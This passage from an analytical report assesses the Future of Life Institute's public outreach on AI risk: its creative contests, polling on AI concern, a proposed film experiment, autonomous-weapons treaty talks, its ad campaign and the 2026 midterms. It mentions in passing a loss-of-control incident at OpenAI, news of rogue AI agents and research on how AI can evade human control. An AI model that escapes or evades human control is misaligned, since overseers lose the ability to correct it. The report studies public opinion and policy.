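The story's premise is that the people building AGI may not want to build it. This is true of some of them, but it makes the race seem less like anyone's fault than it does in the essay. Aguirre thinks that power drives the race, and that each company or country believes it would be the best one to wield it. Many people at AI companies also sincerely expect AGI to do enormous good. A reader who knew only *The Button* might conclude that everyone involved would be relieved by an agreement to stop, and would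 then be surprised by how hard some of them fight regulation. In its description, FLI calls the insiders' perspective the most overlooked in the debate, which is odd, since FLI regularly interviews people who have left AI companies on its own podcast.

### Advocacy and enquiry

In both contests, FLI decided in advance what entrants should conclude. In 2024, an entrant who concluded after three months of study that the danger of superintelligence was small would have failed the most important criterion. In 2025, entrants had to promote a particular essay, and its author was a judge. Critics can reasonably say that this produces advocacy rather than enquiry, and that the results are not evidence for or against FLI's views.

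The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can reply that its 2024 brief acknowledged disagreement about the risk and recommended three pieces that argue against it or list reasons for doubt, including *Don't Fear the Terminator* by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It can also reply that it was open about not being neutral. It titled the 2024 contest a "Creative Contest on the Risks of Superintelligence", and told readers of the EA Forum that the 2025 contest was for media that "raises awareness of AI existential risks".

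The reading list is a weaker defence than it looks. FLI recommended these pieces because an entrant's audience might be sceptical, and it wanted entrants to answer the objections rather than consider whether they were correct. Answering them probably did improve the entries. *Writing Doom* is good largely because its characters keep objecting, and the judges praised its range of perspectives.

Openness is a better defence, because an organisation can fairly pay for advocacy if it says so. FLI was open with the entrants, but they are a tiny part of the eventual audience. The YouTube title of *Writing Doom* calls it an "Award-Winning Short Film" without mentioning that the award came from an organisation that campaigns on the subject, and many viewers will not look that up.

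The 2025 contest is more open to criticism than the 2024 one. The 2024 question, "How might it threaten humanity?", allowed many answers, and the winners covered misuse, surveillance, inequality and loss of control. Entrants have much less freedom when they are asked to promote an essay. According to its website, the essay reflects Aguirre's opinions and is not FLI's official position, although the two are compatible. This distinction means little when Aguirre runs FLI and it is spending over $100,000 to spread his ideas. FLI could have answered most of this criticism by reserving one prize for the best argument against the essay.

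### Who saw the winners

*Writing Doom* is by far the contests' biggest known success. It had about 500,000 views on YouTube in autumn 2025, about a year after the film's release, and 1.2 million according to *Development time for next film project* (Shepherd, 2026), a funding application that was online in October 2026. Most of the views therefore came in its second year. FLI helped to promote the film with a podcast interview, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), and later helped to fund Shepherd's next film, *Seat at the Table*, about an AI executive's daughter who imagines his company's flagship system as a polite, clever child.

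If the average viewer watches a third of a video, as Chen and Abramovitch assume, people have spent 10.8 million minutes watching the film. That is 540 minutes per dollar of the grand prize, or about 150 per dollar of the whole 2024 prize fund, without counting time spent watching the other winners. Promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about eight minutes per dollar.

These figures overstate the contest's return because they leave out the entrants' own time and money. If the 174 or more entries that won nothing took 40 hours each, and that time was worth $20 an hour, the unpaid work would be worth about $140,000, twice the prize fund. Including it would lower the return to around 50 minutes per dollar, which is still respectable. A contest is cheap for FLI mainly because entrants who win nothing bear most of the cost.

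Other organisations have reached more people by making videos themselves. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (2025), by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports 8.9 million views for a video about a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. 80,000 Hours had expected 15,000 to 50,000. The video cost 11 cents per hour of viewing, including staff time. If professionals can underestimate their own video's audience by a factor of more than 100, a panel of judges probably cannot predict which entries will become popular either, which is a reason to give many small prizes instead of a few large ones.

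FLI's results page for 2024 and its announcement of the 2025 winners give no audience figures for any of the works, so a year after the second contest it is unclear whether the distribution plans made any difference. The format of some winners will have limited their audience. *The AI After Tomorrow*, for example, needs a printer and a second player. But a game can hold someone's attention for longer than a video. FLI could learn a good deal by asking the 24 winners how many people downloaded, played or read their work and comparing the answers with the plans they submitted.

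## What polls and experiments show about changing opinion on AI

Most Americans are worried about AI, but this worry had already grown before FLI ran its contests on superintelligence. People are also much more worried about AI's effects on jobs, children and relationships than about extinction. FLI's outreach may have changed some minds, but national polls are a poor way to tell whether it did.

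### Concern since 2022

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited and 9% are more excited than concerned. The more concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since.

Other pollsters get similar results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited people, and in every one more people were negative about AI than positive. The wording still mattered, since 37% of people in Pew's survey chose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and would have had to pick a side without it.

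Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 said the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% a year later, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) found a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in spring 2026. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the level in any one poll, since a panel's biases probably stay fairly constant. But each of these recent polls has a margin of error of about four points, so even the six-point rise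 in 2025 is only just larger than chance could produce.

After three years of warnings, overall concern about extinction was about the same as at the start, but liberals and conservatives had diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Whatever persuaded many liberals had no visible effect on conservatives, whom FLI has worked hard to bring into its coalition.

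Fear for jobs has risen more clearly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a smaller rise on a similar question, from 73% to 79% in a year.

### Where extinction ranks

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation has done large surveys, including *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which covers more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. The ranking is more credible because it is unwelcome to many of the foundation's allies.

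YouGov's spring 2026 poll supports the ranking. It used the same scale for extinction as for other possible results of AI.

| Possible result of AI | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 80% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 78% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 76% |
| Worse mental health problems | 72% |
| End of the human race | 45% |

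Children are also among people's top concerns about AI in other polls. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 61% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years, slightly more than the 58% who expected a negative effect on jobs. Only privacy had a higher figure, at 69%.

A low rank for extinction could mean that people do not mind the prospect or, more plausibly, that they think it unlikely. The usual question, which asks how concerned people are, does not separate the two. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but gives it a one in a thousand chance could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

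This ambiguity may help explain why polls give such different impressions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That is a much weaker statement than YouGov's, because something can threaten survival without ending it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood instead, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

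Jain's result casts some doubt on FLI's theory of change, in which people come to believe something new and then act on it. If that were right, a quarter of the electorate should be treating AI as an emergency. Many of them may think that extinction is far off, or that their vote cannot affect it. If so, FLI's outreach would need to persuade them that the danger is close and that something can be done. To judge by *The Day After*, more films about how bad extinction would be might not help.

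### What 83% agreement means

Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, the press release for FLI's declaration, reports FLI polling in which 83% of Americans agreed with the declaration's most popular principle, "Humanity must remain in control of AI". The second most popular, at 77%, was that companies must not exploit children or undermine their wellbeing through AI interactions that create emotional attachment. The release omits the pollster's name, the polling dates and the sample size.

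The 83% figure is probably about right. In an independent AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

But agreement with a sentence like this is weak evidence of what people want, because hardly anyone would argue that humanity should lose control of AI. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, especially if they haven't thought about the subject. And they don't have to give anything up to agree, so someone can say that humanity must remain in control and also want faster AI progress, lower taxes and no new regulators. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten also wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers, and each party had a similar share who thought promoting innovation was very important.

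The sentence also means different things to different people. FLI thinks control requires a moratorium on superintelligence. Someone annoyed that a computer rejected their job application may agree with it just as strongly but have no view on superintelligence. The 80% in YouGov's poll who worry about less human oversight of decisions probably include many people like this.

Poll questions are more informative when they mention a cost. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. When it offered four options on the pace of development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. These results are better evidence for FLI's position than its own poll, although most people would not notice the cost of slower development. Pollsters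 could ask a harder question, about giving up something people value. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, so a pollster could ask how many years people would wait for new treatments.

### What happens when people hear the warning

Several teams have tested how people respond to warnings about AI, using designs of very different strength.

In 2023, YouGov tested more or less by accident whether hearing a little of FLI's argument changes people's answers about AI. Before asking about extinction, its first poll on the subject asked about a pause on AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks". FLI's open letter that March had called for such a pause in similar words. After complaints that these earlier questions might frighten people, YouGov removed them and reworded the extinction question so that respondents didn't have to accept that AI could end humanity.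 The results were almost identical, so a sentence or two of FLI's argument apparently made no difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because YouGov changed several things at once and polled a slightly different population. A film also exposes people to much more of an argument than a sentence does.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a conversation between two sides, and audience questions. Before and after it, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if development continued unimpeded. They also rated their confidence and how high a priority the world should give the problem.

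Any organiser of a film screening could copy this design cheaply. But people who give up an evening to hear about extinction are unusual, and they may feel pressure to show that it affected them. The design also had no comparison group, and an exit survey cannot show whether anyone still held the same views a month later.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a survey experiment with a stronger design. It tested whether describing AI systems in human terms changes how people see them. Participants answered questions before and after reading one of five packets of text. Four packets described one of two types of AI system, in either human or non-human terms. The fifth, called "Doomsday", was a set of articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included it to check that their method could detect a change, because earlier work suggested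 that risk-focused material can shape how people see AI. It is reasonable to expect such an effect in the minutes after reading, but the test is easy to pass because participants who have just read several alarming articles can guess what the researchers are looking for.

Message testing, in which people react to arguments that a campaign might use, provides the most useful result for campaigners. In August 2026 the research company Engagious (2026) reported that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips, and state safety laws if Congress does nothing. The case for worrying about catastrophe, which relied on warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, was less successful. It was fairly convincing to liberals but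 not to conservatives.

This fits the split in YouGov's polls. The messengers may also be part of the reason, since Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A conservative might listen to a pastor or a retired general instead, and FLI's coalition includes religious leaders. But a message that people find convincing has not necessarily changed their minds, since they may prefer arguments they already accept.

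If Engagious is right, FLI could get many of the safety rules it wants without persuading anyone about the risk of extinction, but it probably couldn't get the moratorium on superintelligence that way.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of existential risk campaigns argue that the attention journalists and lawmakers give to a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less for people whom AI is already harming through biased decisions, surveillance or lost work. Some add that the prediction of catastrophe has little support among experts. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam contrasts the warnings of "doomers" in the headlines with a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, and concludes that the researchers are not concerned. The survey dates from 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

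Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money going into opposing camps has polarised the field. She said policymakers now see AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist, which weakens their response just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

The first complaint is partly about the public, and polls offer some evidence on it. If fear of extinction crowded out other worries, they should fall as it rises. Between March and June 2025, YouGov found the opposite:

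| Concern | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the human race (very or somewhat concerned) | 37% | 43% |
| Misleading deepfakes (very concerned) | 58% | 63% |
| Dependency on technology (very concerned) | 45% | 50% |
| Less human creativity and drive (very concerned) | 44% | 49% |
| Less face-to-face contact (very concerned) | 41% | 46% |

People's specific fears about AI seem to rise and fall with their general worry about it. Even in September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

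This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It is not conclusive, because some other event may have raised all these fears in 2025, and concern about deepfakes might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Settling that would take an experiment with random assignment. Such an experiment would not answer Hickok's complaint, which is about how officials take sides. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, however many issues voters worry about.

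### Why opinion data cannot isolate FLI

Both FLI and its opponents have reasons to exaggerate what outreach has achieved. FLI wants its spending to have made a difference. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed the public's negative view of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", an explanation more comfortable for the industry than one that blames its own conduct.

Most of the rise in the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI came between 2022 and 2023. FLI's open letter, which appeared in that period and received wide coverage, may have contributed to the rise. But so may ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and gave millions of people their first experience of a chatbot. Since then, FLI has run two contests on superintelligence, started paying online creators and launched an advertising campaign, but the share is the same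 as it was in 2023.

The outreach may still have had an effect, since concern might otherwise have fallen as people got used to AI. Experience with the technology seems to matter a good deal. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country negatively, compared with 29% of heavy users. Some of that gap must be due to people avoiding a technology they dislike, but if using AI also makes people friendlier towards it, its spread should have reduced concern.

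Other influences have pushed opinion the other way. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans fear that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. Other groups have also been warning the public about extinction. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the subject, had 5.8 million views on YouTube, and a video with Senator Bernie Sanders about superhuman AI went viral. The events of 2026, including the loss-of-control incident at OpenAI, were another influence. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a mid-September poll that followed warnings from industry figures, and Quinnipiac's 73% came two weeks later. Crediting those results to a film would require ruling out the news as their cause.

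Even dramatic news seems to have had little effect on people's general view of AI. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September, after the incident and the warnings, 53% said the same.

Opinion on concrete subjects can move faster. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly. A data center affects a particular town and its electricity bills, and residents can object at a meeting. Superintelligence has no location or date, which makes opinion about it harder to change.

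The audience for FLI's creative work is also too small to show up in national figures. The 1.2 million views of *Writing Doom* certainly did not all come from different American adults, but even if they had, the viewers would be less than half of one percent of the adult population. If the film had converted all of them, a national poll still could not detect the change.

### A test that would

FLI could measure the effect of a film quite easily. Suppose it wanted to know what *Writing Doom* does to people who see it:

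1. Recruit adults from a panel, leave out anyone who has already seen the film, and ask their views on AI among questions on other subjects.
2. Assign them at random to watch *Writing Doom* or a comedy of similar length about something else.
3. Question everyone immediately afterwards.
4. Question them again three months later, in a survey that does not mention the film.
5. Compare everyone assigned to one film with everyone assigned to the other, including people who stopped watching.

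Random assignment controls for the influence of layoffs, chatbots and security incidents, because both groups are exposed to them over the same three months. The delay matters because effects can fade, as some did after the film *The Day After*.

The survey should ask people to rank AI against other issues, since agreement alone shows little. Questions about surveillance and biased decisions would also test the distraction objection. FLI could give every respondent a link for writing to their representative and count how many use it.

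The number of people needed depends mainly on how small an effect FLI wants to be able to detect. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group who complete the last survey, and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a d of 0.1 is about five percentage points. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The last term, r, is the correlation between people's answers before and after. It reduces the number of people needed because their first answers predict much of the variation in the last survey.

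Annenberg's survey gives realistic values for how stable opinions are and how many panelists return. People's views of AI's effect on the country correlated at 0.64 with their views four months earlier, and 93% of the panel came back.

| Effect at three months | In percentage points | Needed in each group at the end | To recruit in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 10 | 231 | about 500 |
| d = 0.1 | 5 | 926 | about 2,000 |
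| d = 0.05 | 2.5 | 3,703 | about 8,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. If a film moved opinion by five points on the day and half of that shift remained three months later, detecting the remainder would take the largest version of the study. An ordinary commercial panel would lose more people than Annenberg's did, so FLI should recruit extra people at the start.

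If each participant cost $15, the middle version would cost about $30,000 and the largest $120,000. One percent of FLI's $8 million advertising budget would pay for the middle version more than twice.

An important limitation is that the experiment would measure the film's effect on people FLI pays to watch it, who differ from people who find it on YouTube. The YouTube viewers may be more interested, or they may already agree with the film, which would leave little room for it to change their opinions.

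The advertising campaign needs a different study design, because FLI wants to know how advertisements affect people who come across them in normal life. In March 2026 the advertisements were running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Comparing those states with the rest of the country would be misleading if FLI chose them for political reasons, since opinion there might have been changing anyway. FLI could instead list similar local media markets, randomly choose which get the advertisements first, and survey all of them before the others get theirs. This would cost little beyond the surveys, because FLI has to choose some markets to start in anyway.

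## Whether public attention has turned into policy

FLI's outreach has reached a large audience and won some unusual political allies, but few government decisions clearly result from it. Its films on autonomous weapons have not led to a treaty. Its 2026 campaign ran during an election in which supporters of AI regulation did very well, largely because Democrats did. The government action most clearly connected with FLI that year was in Florida, where FLI worked directly with the state.

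### The argument over mass campaigns

FLI argues that governments will not act on AI unless the public pushes them to. Aguirre told the North Carolina news site Cardinal & Pine that only the government could still correct the course of AI, and that people had to demand it. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition supporting an FLI declaration, says that signatures give "brave lawmakers a political mandate". On this view, many officials would like to regulate AI but will not take on a rich industry until voters make it politically safe.

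For a decade, the AI safety movement's donors mostly funded efforts to persuade experts and officials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and many of the people they supported found work in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. An official who already understands a problem can act on it without waiting for an election, but the next administration can undo the work. The law firm WilmerHale notes in its advice to clients, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), that the US AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice, and expects Congress to ask whether changes in staff and leadership have weakened it.

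Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that would help policymakers understand how AI can evade human control. A couple of years after founding the non-profit Palisade Research, he decided that there was plenty of such research but too few people explaining it to the public, so he tried that as well.

Merve Hickok's warning about polarisation is the main argument against mass campaigns. But her organisation is listed as an endorser on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the FLI document that Ekō is promoting, so she presumably does not object to every public campaign. Chris Lehane of OpenAI fears a more violent backlash. He blamed "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One attack is weak evidence about the effects of outreach, and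 Lehane's company would benefit from quieter critics. But campaigners who tell millions of people that a few companies may kill everyone should expect a few of those people to react dangerously.

David Sacks and the industry's political groups accuse well-funded activists of manufacturing the alarm, partly to get regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thinks by contrast that many people in AI safety may be too friendly with AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

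A final view is that nobody should judge a film or a prize by the laws that follow, because culture changes slowly. FLI has not argued this outright, but it describes its outreach team's purpose as improving awareness and understanding, and does not mention legislation. The argument is a fair defence of the award but is harder to accept for work on superintelligence. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that people had "a year or two to get a handle on things", and if he is right, slow cultural change will come too late.

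### Seventy-five million views and no treaty

FLI's two films about autonomous weapons are the longest test of whether public attention turns into policy. *Slaughterbots* came out nine years ago, and by one of FLI's own counts the two films have more than 75 million views. FLI wanted a binding treaty. Diplomats had their best chance yet to start negotiating one at a five-day review of the UN convention on conventional weapons in Geneva in November 2026.

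They failed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the week:

1. A clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen would have accepted a deadline of one year.
2. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
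3. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the majority offered to negotiate "an instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, leaving open whether it would be binding.
4. Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the convention's 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement".

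A treaty already had broad support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. The obstacle was the convention's consensus rule, which lets one determined government block the other 127. More views in countries that already want a treaty would not have changed the outcome, and the Russian government does not depend on public opinion in the way FLI's theory requires.

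The films may have helped to build the majority, but there is little sign that diplomats credit them. In a detailed account of the negotiations, Løvold mentions no film and attributes the Russian delegation's refusal to a reported lack of instructions from Moscow. FLI lists the films among its proudest achievements for the views they drew and for "raising the alarm", but does not claim that any government changed its position because of them. The weapons themselves are also a much stronger argument now than in 2017. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, pointed out after the conference that armies are already using the technology in battle.

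FLI's direct approach to governments worked no better than its films. The ministers' calls for treaty negotiations in September 2026 came from a New York forum that FLI co-sponsored with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Like the films, the forum mostly persuaded governments that had no reason to use their veto.

Supporters could still write a treaty outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, without the United States or Russia. Public support would matter more in that case, because no single country could block the text and each additional signature would count. But such a treaty would not bind the countries that stayed out, probably including those whose autonomous weapons matter most.

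### Advertisements in five states

FLI's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI set aside up to $8 million, of which $1.2 million, or about 11 cents per resident, went to television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina.

The Future of Life Institute's two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show carpenters, farmers, and children playing guitar and riding bikes. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us". The other ends, "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The narration that journalists quoted does not mention superintelligence or extinction. This omission fits the priorities people report in polls, but a lawmaker who hears from people moved by the advertisements will learn little about whether they want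 a moratorium on superintelligence.

Hardin wrote at the launch that the campaign would show how far policymakers were from their constituents and help further AI safety measures. He gave no target for judging its success. He also wrote that several of the states were already considering AI laws. Even if one passed, FLI would therefore have to show that the advertisements had helped. Neither Hardin in his announcement nor FLI in its statement after the midterms named a bill in any of the five states.

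FLI's side did well in the elections in those states. Democrats took Republican Senate seats in Iowa, Maine and North Carolina. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the money in AI politics, reports that a pro-AI group spent about $1 million on the losing Republican in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. Laurie Buckhout, whom the industry's largest political network supported, lost a House race in North Carolina.

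However, these results are very weak evidence about the advertisements' effect. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists seven Senate seats that changed hands, four of them in states outside FLI's initial campaign (Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas). Kentucky, where FLI advertised, is not on the list. One would expect this pattern if the advertisements had no effect, although it does not rule out a small one.

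Florida was not among the five states either. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, both mainly about companion chatbots. The measures are modest, since neither restricts what a company can build, but FLI's role is clear because it is the state's named partner. This is a point in favour of direct persuasion, though public opinion may also have helped, since a governor is more likely to take up a subject that worries parents.

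### The declaration and the assembly

FLI's coalition drafted the Pro-Human AI Declaration in workshops, ratified it in New Orleans and published it in March 2026. Its 33 principles include labelling bots so that people know when they are dealing with one, denying AI legal personhood, and holding executives criminally liable when their products cause certain serious harms. Hardin names supporters as different as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to the petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, campaigners aim to gather a million backers before delivering the text to policymakers.

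On 15 September the coalition met in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, which drew more than 650 people by FLI's count. Senator Bernie Sanders called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, said that Congress would take too long and that the president should act on his own. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

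It is tempting to credit the assembly with Warren's support, but a great deal else happened that month:

- Early in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- In the week before the assembly, Sanders held a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, reports that many politicians wanted immediate action after disturbing news from Anthropic.
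- Over the weekend before it, some of the most powerful people in AI endorsed slowing down, according to Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*.

Any of these could have moved Warren more than a conference did. Sanders and Casar, who both spoke at the assembly, already had their bill, so FLI did not need to persuade them. An event like this is more likely to matter by reducing the political risk for undecided politicians. A Republican senator, for example, may find it easier to support regulation after seeing Bannon, fellow Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals on the programme.

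The coalition's members agree on less than its slogan suggests. Sanders wants a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips. A president could pursue both policies, but they would be awkward to combine in a negotiation. Curi concluded that it is "far from settled" whether such alliances will lead to policy.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman, saw the midterms as a victory for AI regulation "in both ruby red and navy blue states".

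Most analysts who looked at the whole election were more cautious. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale called AI a "newly prominent issue" among many factors. Chow (2026) gave AI more weight in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, arguing that anger over data centers helped shape some key races.

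In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This seems to contradict Hashim, but it shows only that people cared about the subject, not how many of them would have voted differently without it. A voter can name several major factors, and someone who was going to vote Democratic anyway can sincerely say that AI was one of them.

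A better test is how candidates did when their party affiliation and their AI backing should have had opposite effects on their chances. Public First, a network that gets much of its money from Anthropic, supported candidates from both parties who favoured AI safety rules. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by the industry's network, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First. If voters had chosen candidates mainly for their views on AI, Singer and the other Republicans Public First supported should have done better. Voters may not have known which network supported which candidate, but that would also count against Kleinman's interpretation.

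Results are mixed in contests between candidates of the same party. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who spoke at FLI's assembly, lost a congressional primary that centred on AI safety. But a group that wants to make AI money "politically toxic" opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, and he lost. A Democratic wave does not explain his loss.

The local ballot measures on data centers are the strongest evidence that AI changed votes, because they carry no party labels. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures in ten states. FLI mentions data centers in its political statements, but its films, contests and advertisements are not about them, and people had obvious local reasons to object.

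There is stronger evidence for FLI's general claim that politicians respond to the public. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic messages about holding technology companies to account. It had found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and has endorsed FLI's declaration, so it has reason to make the trend look impressive. But campaigns usually test a message before they spend heavily on it, and a change this large suggests that many of them found the same anger among voters. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington, which again are not FLI's main concerns.

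The industry is partly right that the warnings have rich backers, including a company that might gain from regulation. By Gage's count, AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million on the elections. Groups that favour safety rules or want to curb the industry's power spent $44.4 million of that, and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. But most of the rise in public concern had happened by 2023, long before this spending, and Anthropic's money can hardly explain why dozens of towns voted against data centers. The theory that safety groups are helping Anthropic also fits FLI poorly, because the moratorium on superintelligence that FLI wants would apply to Anthropic too.

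Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI in the first few months of 2027, probably with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. If the election leaves Democrats with 56 Senate seats, they will need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, though President Trump would still have to sign the law. Those four votes and the signature will be harder to get if Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. The defeat of most of Public First's Republicans makes this view somewhat more likely to spread, although Hashim thinks the scale of the losses may instead free Republicans to defy Trump.

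### Which results belong to outreach

The table sets the main outcomes beside FLI's part in them and the other likely causes.

| Outcome | FLI's part | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's counsellor training and harm-reporting form | Named partner of the state | Public worry about companion chatbots |
| 98 states support a treaty on autonomous weapons | Two films and a forum for ministers | Other campaigners, and use of the weapons in war |
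| Warren backs a pause | Hosted an assembly the day before | News from Anthropic, AI leaders' statements, Sanders's bill and briefing |
| Industry-backed candidates lose in four of the five advertising states | Advertised there | The Democratic wave and other groups' spending |
| Voters reject data centers | None apparent | Electricity bills and local objections |
| Congress becomes likelier to pass an AI law | One of many groups calling for regulation | Democratic majorities and the industry's defeats |

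Only Florida's programme has a documented link to FLI, and that link is a partnership with officials. This does not prove that mass outreach fails, because a comparison like this one favours direct persuasion. Working directly with officials leaves a record with names and dates, but there is almost no record of a voter who saw an advertisement and later complained to a senator.

The two approaches also depend on each other. Public anger can put AI on Congress's agenda, as it seems to have done in 2026, but someone still has to write the bill, and voters do not usually specify how regulators should test a model. Similarly, Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to policy only because an official already knew the answer. FLI's large policy team could provide that expertise in 2027. A new law containing provisions that FLI proposed would be much better evidence of its influence than the election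 was.

### From prizes to paid advertising

FLI has not explained why it moved from awards and contests to paid advertising. It lists the advertisements on the same page as the award, the podcast and the contests, as if they were the same kind of work.

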